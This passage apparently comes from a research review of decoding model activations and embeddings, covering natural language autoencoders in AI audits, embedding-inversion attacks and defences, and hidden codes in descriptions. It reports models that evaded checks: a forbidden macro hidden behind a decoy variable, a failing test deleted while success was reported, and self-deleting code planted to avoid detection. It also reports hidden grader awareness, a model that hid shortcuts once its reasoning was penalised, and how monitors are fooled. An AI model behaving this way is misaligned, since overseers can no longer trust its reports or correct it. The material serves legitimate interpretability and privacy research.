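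It's also hard to tell where the NLA's information came from. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model organism, so it had learned about the fictional study too. When it mentioned the study, it may have decoded the study from the activation, or decoded only chocolate and filled in the rest from its training. The difference matters little for finding out what the model has learned, because the copy learned it from the same documents, but more for finding out whether the model was representing reward models when it wrote the recipe.

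A case from the Opus 4.6 audit has the same problem. Anthropic gave the model a question about animal welfare in the format of a well-known experiment, published in December 2024, in which a fictional company called Jones Foods wanted an AI to play down the subject. The model's answer showed no sign of recognizing the experiment, but the NLA's descriptions named Jones Foods and December 2024. Anthropic interpreted this as knowledge the model had but didn't state. But the NLA's reader was a fine-tuned version of Opus 4.6, so it could have recognized the format from the activations and supplied the names from its own memory. Li and colleagues separated these possibilities by teaching invented facts to only one of the two models, which isn't possible with an experiment that both models have already learned about.

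### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

Anthropic reports several more cases from early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In one training task, the instructions forbade macros. The model used one anyway and began its script with an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The NLA described this as a signal to possible checkers and a trick to hide the script's intent, although the model had written nothing about grading. A human reviewer might well have suspected the same thing because the variable was unused.

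In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but the SAE showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the descriptions because so many of them mentioned a grader, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature.

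That may be right, but descriptions of nearby tokens can share the same error. The instructions also told the model that most of its reward depended on the failing tests, so the idea of grading in the NLA's output could have come from the prompt. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader influenced the model's actions in either case.

NLAs add more when their descriptions conflict with the reason the model gives. An early version of Mythos Preview got around a restriction on editing files by planting code that deleted itself after running. In a code comment, the model explained that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The NLA described it as a cleanup to avoid detection, and SAE features related to strategic manipulation were active at the same point. The NLA added less in another case, where the model accidentally saw the answer to a task, used it, and wrote in its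 reasoning that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The NLA's descriptions mentioned avoiding suspicion, which was already clear from the reasoning.

The descriptions can also suggest a more innocent explanation. When a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script, the model planned to leave a place for the user to add it later. Features related to secrecy and policy violations were active, but the NLA's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model knew it was getting around a check but did not consider this wrong.

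For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured awareness of tests by reading the activation just before each response began, rather than sampling random tokens. The model often stores information there about what it is going to write. In simulated conversations that didn't mention a test, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of one, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary Claude Code use, only 7 of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed such awareness.

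This comparison is more convincing than the one for Opus 4.6 because it includes far more ordinary use and doesn't give the NLA 50 chances to make a mistake. However, a separate detector, built from the difference between activations on prompts that did and did not mention a test, agreed only weakly with the NLA. Anthropic considers the detector noisy, but there is no known correct answer to check either method against, so the disagreement could equally come from errors in the NLA.

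By November 2026, NLAs were in common use in pre-release audits, according to Bazzani and Mossing, whose two examples both come from Anthropic. One concerns Claude Opus 4.8, which seemed to reason about a grader when neither the prompt nor its own output mentioned grading. The NLA is less likely to have taken the idea from the text here than in the case of the deleted test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 says in its summary of the audit that the model's tendency to reason about grading has only modest effects on its behaviour but is a trend worth watching.

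The tendency persisted in the next models. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, summarizes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June. By its account, about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating showed hidden awareness of grading. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, but not the code itself. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote openly about being tested, and did so significantly more often than earlier models.

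### Selection, independence and cost

Anthropic selected these cases, and most of them began with behaviour that already looked suspicious. In such cases, a description of bad intentions is likely to seem right even if it is wrong. An auditor deciding how far to trust a new description would also need to know how often the NLA's descriptions had misled investigators, which can't be determined from selected cases.

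Anthropic also trained the models, built the reader and decided what to publish, and it has an interest in its method looking useful and its models looking safe. It did publish unflattering results, including the cover-ups and the NLA's poor performance on the blackmail test, so the selection wasn't simply self-promotion. But outside researchers generally cannot access Claude's activations, so they can test the method only on open models and cannot repeat these audits. Claude models also wrote the descriptions, graded the reports in the hidden-objective trial and acted as the auditor, and models from one family may share blind spots.

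The compute an NLA needs makes it even harder to know what an audit has missed. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing 50 positions takes about 25,000 tokens, and describing every position in a 100,000-token coding session would take 50 million. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic scanned samples of training transcripts using SAE features, which take much less compute, and then examined the most concerning transcripts more closely. Such an audit may never apply the NLA to a transcript where the SAE features and the model's behaviour both look normal, even though hidden reasoning would be hardest to detect there by other means.

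These audits all examined activations that a model computed while processing text, and none covered the vector memory that some AI agents keep between sessions. An auditor of such a memory would have to find out what text its vectors encode and whether the agent acts on them, possibly long after the conversation that produced them.

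## Training representations to resist or to allow decoding

Most of the vectors discussed so far came from models whose developers did not consider decoding. But training can make vectors harder to decode, which is useful to a company that stores embeddings, or easier to decode, which is useful to a developer who wants to audit a model's hidden states. Either effect can also be unintended.

### Three ways to defeat a reader

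Suppose a toy hidden state for the Okafor sentence has two numbers. The first is the dose in tens of milligrams, and the second is the shift, with 1 for night and −1 for day. The state is (5, 1).

Training could remove the shift and leave (5, 0). Neither a reader nor the model's own later layers can then recover it. If the model later has to write "night" or "day" and both are equally likely, it has to guess, which adds one bit to its loss on that word. If no later prediction depends on the shift, removing it doesn't increase the loss.

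Training could also keep the shift but make it hard to extract. The model might replace the second number with twenty numbers, each 1 or −1, whose product is 1 for night and −1 for day. Any nineteen of them give no information about whether it is night or day, so a reader has to discover that it must multiply all twenty. The model's later layers have to do the same multiplication, so the model needs more width and computation. A secret key avoids most of this overhead, which is why KV-Cloak hardly slows the server that holds the matrices.

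Finally, the model could encode the shift in a form the reader wasn't trained on. If it rotates the whole state by 90 degrees, the state becomes (−1, 5). Once the later layers have adjusted, the model's output is exactly the same as before, so its task performance doesn't suffer. A reader trained on the old arrangement would report a dose of −10 milligrams, but one retrained on new examples would recover the correct dose.

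Ordinary training rarely removes information about the prompt in the strict sense, because of the injectivity theorem. In practice, "removed" means that the difference between two states has become so small that rounding or noise hides it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows how to tell some of these cases apart using probes, simple classifiers that read one fact from a weighted sum of an activation's numbers. When a model continued training, the accuracy of probes fitted to its earlier activations fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps. The new activations still contained the information, since the old probes worked again in all nine tests once Dingeto mapped the new activations to the old ones. This map was fitted to pairs of old and new activations from the same texts, without labels. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so real drift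 is more complex than the toy example.

In another experiment, Dingeto trained a model to bring each hidden state closer to a reconstruction of it. This time, freshly trained probes failed too, although the model predicted text as well as before. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone. That is probably right, but a probe that takes weighted sums would also fail to compute the product of twenty numbers, even when given all twenty. The failure of fresh probes therefore can't fully distinguish information that was removed from information that is hard to extract.

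### Noise, guarantees and learned transformations

The simplest way to protect an embedding is to add random noise before releasing it:

$$y = z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $z$ is the clean embedding, $y$ is the released one, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise in each number. Morris and colleagues had found that $\sigma = 0.01$ makes vec2text much less accurate but barely affects the embeddings' usefulness. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy on GTR-base. Vec2text's token F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.87 on clean embeddings to 0.50 on noisy ones, and its BLEU fell from 0.63 to 0.13.

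Differential privacy also uses noise, but chooses the amount to give a guarantee. In its simplest form, a random procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two texts $x$ and $x'$ and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in S]$$

If $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 2, an attacker who initially thinks "night nurse" and "day nurse" equally likely can be at most two-thirds sure of either after seeing the vector, however well trained the attacker is. But the guarantee also limits search, because search needs different texts to have clearly different vectors.

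Learned defences try to avoid this trade-off by treating the text and the task separately. Liu, Yao and colleagues, in *Eguard*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, pass each embedding through a 24-layer network that turns it into a protected version $\hat{e}$. They train the network to keep the task's error low while also reducing the mutual information between the text and $\hat{e}$:

$$I(x;\hat{e}) = H(x) - H(x \mid \hat{e})$$

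This is the number of bits by which seeing $\hat{e}$ reduces uncertainty about the text. If four texts are equally likely beforehand and two remain possible afterwards, the reduction is 1 bit. The training also uses pairs of antonyms, such as "hot" and "cold", to keep the protected vectors useful for telling meanings apart.

The table shows their results for T5 embeddings on a question-retrieval task, with a GPT-2 decoder as the attacker. FGSM and FreeLB are forms of adversarial training, which prepares a model for small harmful changes to its input. DPforward and Sanitization are based on differential privacy.

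| Defence | Token F1 of the recovered text | Retrieval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 96.9 |
| FreeLB | 0.46 | 84.4 |
| FGSM | 0.36 | 80.3 |
| Sanitization | 0.24 | 50.2 |
| DPforward | 0.22 | 48.9 |
| Eguard | 0.04 | 96.7 |

On these figures, differential privacy reduces retrieval accuracy by about half, while Eguard leaves it almost unchanged. Eguard did similarly well on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, reducing the attack's F1 from 0.94 to 0.05. When Liu and colleagues trained the network on one embedding model and used it on another, protection and accuracy got worse, so a company would probably need to train it separately for each embedding model it uses.

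### An attacker who trains on the noise

Wang and colleagues worked out why vec2text does so badly on noisy embeddings. Its corrector relies on the difference between the stolen embedding and the embedding of its latest guess $\hat{x}$. If the embedding service adds noise to everything it returns, that difference is

$$(z - \phi(\hat{x})) + (\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)$$

The first bracket is the error that the corrector has to detect. The second contains two separate noise terms, and its length is about 0.39 for an embedding of 768 numbers with $\sigma = 0.01$. In the Nabo Gass example, the guess with the wrong birthday and town had a cosine of 0.99 with the target. If both vectors have length 1, they are only about 0.14 apart, so the noise would be nearly three times as long as the error.

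However, noise of this size makes the text harder to extract without removing the information. The noise is spread over 768 directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 along each. For the stolen embedding to be closer to the wrong biography than to the right one, the noise would have to exceed 0.07, or seven standard deviations, along the line between the two biographies' embeddings.

Wang and colleagues therefore put a denoiser in front of vec2text. Training a denoiser normally requires clean vectors to aim for, and they assumed that the attacker has none. They used a formula from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which gives the denoiser's average error from noisy data alone:

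$$\lVert h(y) - y \rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,h(y) - d\sigma^2$$

Here $h$ is the denoiser, $d$ is the embedding's dimension, and $\mathrm{div}\,h$ measures how strongly the output follows small changes in the input. The first term keeps the output close to the observed vector, and the second penalizes copying the noise.

In one dimension, suppose the clean values have mean 0 and variance 3, the noise has variance 1, and the denoiser multiplies each noisy value by $a$. The attacker can measure the variance of the noisy values, which is 4, so the estimate of the denoiser's mean squared error is $4(a-1)^2 + 2a - 1$. This is smallest at $a = 0.75$, the same factor an attacker with the clean values would choose.

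They then trained the denoiser and the inverter together, and cleaned both the stolen embedding and the embedding of each guess before every correction. The table shows the results on GTR-base for texts of up to 32 tokens.

| Attack | Embeddings attacked | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text trained on clean embeddings | Noisy | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| vec2text trained on noisy embeddings | Noisy | 0.58 | 0.19 |
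| Denoiser and inverter trained separately | Noisy | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Full denoising attack | Noisy | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| vec2text trained on clean embeddings | Clean | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The new attack reached a token F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the baseline, vec2text trained on noisy embeddings. This recovered about two-thirds of what the baseline had lost to the noise. The attack also beat the baseline on kinds of text it had not trained on. F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.77 on medical exam questions, but only from 0.27 to 0.33 on longer news articles, where even the attack on clean embeddings reached 0.43. When Wang and colleagues doubled the noise without retraining, F1 on the original kinds of text was still 0.72. These scores measure token overlap, so they don't show how many names or doses the attack recovered correctly.

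The embeddings in the first four rows all have the same protection. A company that tested its noise only against the released version of vec2text would see an F1 of 0.50 and might overestimate the protection. The attacker chooses a method after the company has chosen its defence, and can send texts to the service to learn how the defence behaves. Wang and colleagues calculate that embedding one text ten times is enough to estimate $\sigma$ to within about 1%. A defence therefore has to be tested against an attacker trained to defeat it, because weaker tests mostly measure how unfamiliar the protected vectors are to the attacker.

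A real attacker might do even better than this one by requesting many noisy embeddings of each of their own texts and averaging them, which would give nearly clean training examples. The company could prevent this by always returning the same noisy vector for the same text.

Liu and colleagues report that Eguard withstands adaptive attacks, and that replacing GPT-2 with decoders of 7 to 9 billion parameters left F1 at about 0.04. A larger decoder is a harder test only if it was trained on pairs of texts and protected embeddings. An F1 of 0.04 is also surprisingly low, since ALGEN's generator scored 0.07 on a similar measure by writing common words when given random vectors. The decoder attacking Eguard may therefore have scored poorly because it received inputs unlike those it was trained on.

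The training objective doesn't guarantee protection either. Nobody can compute the mutual information between text and vector exactly, so Liu and colleagues train another network to estimate it. Their formula takes the highest value that any such network could produce, so the one they train can miss a connection that an attacker later discovers. Since retrieval still works 96.7% of the time, the protected vectors must still differ for most questions. An attacker with a list of likely questions and access to the service could embed each one and look for a match.

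### Codes hidden in descriptions

A natural language autoencoder has a related problem. Its verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together, so they could develop a code that human readers would not notice. For example, the number of commas in a description might encode information for the reconstructor.

To look for such codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. A code based on commas would probably not have survived translation. Making the descriptions more coherent or cutting them to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also removed content, so the larger drops are weak evidence about codes.

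The warm-up seems to matter, since some early runs without it drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough training would probably produce codes even with the warm-up, though they haven't seen this happen.

Rewriting also can't expose a code made of meanings. Suppose the verbalizer writes "overdose" for every routine dose and "routine dose" for every overdose, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. A French translation would preserve the swap. Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can detect this. Let $\sigma$ now stand for any consistent relabelling of texts. If the verbalizer $AV$ applies it and the reconstructor $AR$ undoes it, then

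$$(AR \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ AV) = AR \circ AV$$

The rebuilt activations don't change, so neither does the FVE, but an auditor who takes the words literally gets every dose wrong.

Zhang and Turner came close to producing such an NLA in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. They trained one for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, except that Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the warm-up. After reinforcement learning, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA warmed up on honest summaries. But a grader judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the other NLA's claims.

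The true fragments, rather than a code in the false claims, may explain most of this result. Even when told to lie, Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about those last words reached an FVE of 0.67. Zhang and Turner also suggest that the false claims vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn, which would amount to a code.

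They also found that training discards text that doesn't help reconstruction. When they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm-up, reinforcement learning removed the sentence from all descriptions within 100 rounds.

Dingeto found clearer codes in artificial stories and market scenes, made by filling in the blanks of a template so that the correct description was always known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer used false words that the reconstructor relied on. When Dingeto gave the descriptions to a separate reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output, the false words lost most of their effect, but the true ones still worked. In one case, the verbalizer put a code in a blank whose value the activation could not have contained, because the model had not read that far.

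Codes are harder to find in NLAs for real models. Denamganaï tested for them in two released NLAs by having each one's reconstructor read the other's descriptions. The task was to pick out a true account of a conversation from a set of similar false ones. With descriptions from Qwen2.5-7B's NLA, the outside reconstructor did as well as the NLA's own. With descriptions from Gemma-3-12B's NLA, its own reconstructor did better than the outside one by about 12 percentage points on the measure described below, which suggests some private conventions. But when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, Gemma's own reconstructor did worse than the outside one, and nobody has explained why.

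Denamganaï's study draws on emergent communication, a field that examines how agents that must cooperate develop their own signals. Training an NLA resembles a game in which a speaker sees an object and a listener has to draw it from the speaker's message. An auditor plays a different game, in which the listener has to choose the true account from several candidates. NLA training does not reward a description for ruling out an account that is close but false.

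To measure how well descriptions support the auditor's game, Denamganaï had a language model write short true accounts of about 95 conversations per model, and up to eight false versions of each with one or two claims changed. A judge read the NLA's description and chose the account it supported. The score $A$ is the share of false accounts that the judge ranked below the true one. Some line-ups give away the answer, so Denamganaï also measured a floor $F$ using a description of some other conversation, and reported the gain:

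$$\frac{A - F}{1 - F}$$

The description achieved 12% of the possible gain for Qwen ($A$ was 0.615 and $F$ was 0.563) and about 25% for Gemma, compared with more than 90% for a judge who read the conversation itself. Judges were much better at telling which conversation a description came from, so the descriptions conveyed the general subject but lost most of the details that separate true accounts from false ones. Private conventions can't be the main reason for these failures, since both NLAs failed the test and only one showed such conventions.

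Denamganaï also tested whether a fact about the model's own processing could be recovered, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. A probe could detect this in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could infer little about its effect. Descriptions from the logit lens and an activation oracle also revealed less than the probe, although the oracle was only asked to "Describe this text", and auditors normally use oracles differently. An auditor who knows what to look for may therefore learn more from a simple probe than from fluent descriptions.

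### Training the model to stay readable

Most attempts to improve descriptions change the model that reads the representations. Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depended on, but the verbalizer raised its score by merging and rearranging sentences, without increasing the number of such claims.

Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, trains the observed model instead. It attaches small classifiers, called heads, to one of the model's layers and trains them together with the model. Each head takes a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers and has to predict something whose right answer is known, such as whether a particular word occurred in the recent text. Training minimizes

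$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$ is the heads' error, and $w$ sets how much the heads count. The model therefore has a reason to keep the chosen content where a simple reader can find it. Ordinary next-token training provides no such reason, which fits how little Badger's decoders recovered from models trained that way.

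A head and a model trained together could develop a private code, so Dingeto measured readability only with new probes trained afterwards. On the artificial stories, these probes recovered all the chosen content. NLAs later trained on the model's activations described that content correctly almost every time. No private codes appeared in any of the five runs.

Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small language model, with different numbers of chosen words. The table shows how much worse the model became at predicting text, and the chance that a new probe scores a case where the word is present higher than one where it is absent.

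| Chosen words | Increase in prediction loss (nats per token) | Chance of ranking the right case higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.010 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 512 | 0.14 to 0.20 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

A nat is about 1.44 bits. An increase of 0.010 nats raises the model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between, by 1%, and Dingeto could not distinguish this increase from zero. With 512 words, perplexity rises by 15% to 22%, which is a large increase. The hidden state has only 768 numbers, so keeping 512 words separately readable leaves less capacity for other information.

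The training setup must also keep the heads from reaching low error by guessing. In one version with 512 words, they learned to answer "absent" every time, which was nearly always right because each word was rare. Their error was low, but a new probe could not decode anything. Giving equal weight to present and absent cases solved this.

Making activations readable with RECAP improved the NLA's descriptions but did not make them reliable. On the Pythia model trained with RECAP, 44% of the words that a new NLA's descriptions attributed to the text actually appeared there, compared with 6% without RECAP. Some of the false words still helped reconstruction. The probes were much better at distinguishing true claims from false ones than the NLA was at producing true ones, and ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time.

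This also helped against tampering. Dingeto simulated someone who replaces a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the replacement that least harms the reconstruction. Choosing the word this way avoided about 87% of the usual drop in the reconstruction score, so the score was a poor guide to whether the description was true. Probes on the RECAP model still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time, while probes on the ordinary model were at chance.

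The main limit for an auditor is that someone must choose the content and know the right answers in advance. Dingeto's heads on Pythia learned facts about the text, which an auditor could check by reading it. Training a head to indicate that the model represents a dose as dangerous would require examples where researchers already know what the model represents as dangerous. The training did not make words that Dingeto had not chosen any easier to check.

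RECAP also shows only that the activation stores a fact, not that the model uses it. Overwriting the chosen content hardly changed the model's behavior, so a model could in principle keep a readable copy there and do its reasoning elsewhere. Readability also declined within a few hundred steps of further training without the heads, so a developer would have to maintain it whenever the model changes.

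### Resistance by design and by accident

Researchers have trained models to defeat monitors that read their activations. A company can choose a defence for its embeddings and measure the result, but it usually has to accept either worse search results or protection that a better attack may overcome.

Accidental resistance is easier to miss because nobody is looking for it. The plainest example is in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026), which describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The same might happen to activations if developers penalized a model whenever a reader decoded something unwelcome from them, although Google's result does not show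 that it would.

The accidental resistance researchers have found in vectors is milder. Drift broke Dingeto's old probes, but a simple map repaired them. The private codes developed between the two halves of a reader and didn't change the model being observed. Some failures come entirely from the reader's training. For example, the oracles learned to ignore a secret, and Bazzani and Mossing found that NLAs were less useful for some tasks after longer training. Lek and colleagues reduced invented claims by changing only how they trained the NLA.

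Dingeto's experiment with reconstructions is the most worrying exception. It was meant to make activations easier to explain, but it reduced what a new probe could read from them without making the model's predictions worse. A developer who watched only the reconstruction score and the model's performance would have missed the problem. The experiment used a small model and artificial text, so it doesn't show how likely this is in a frontier model, but it is a reason for developers to keep testing with new probes on facts they already know.
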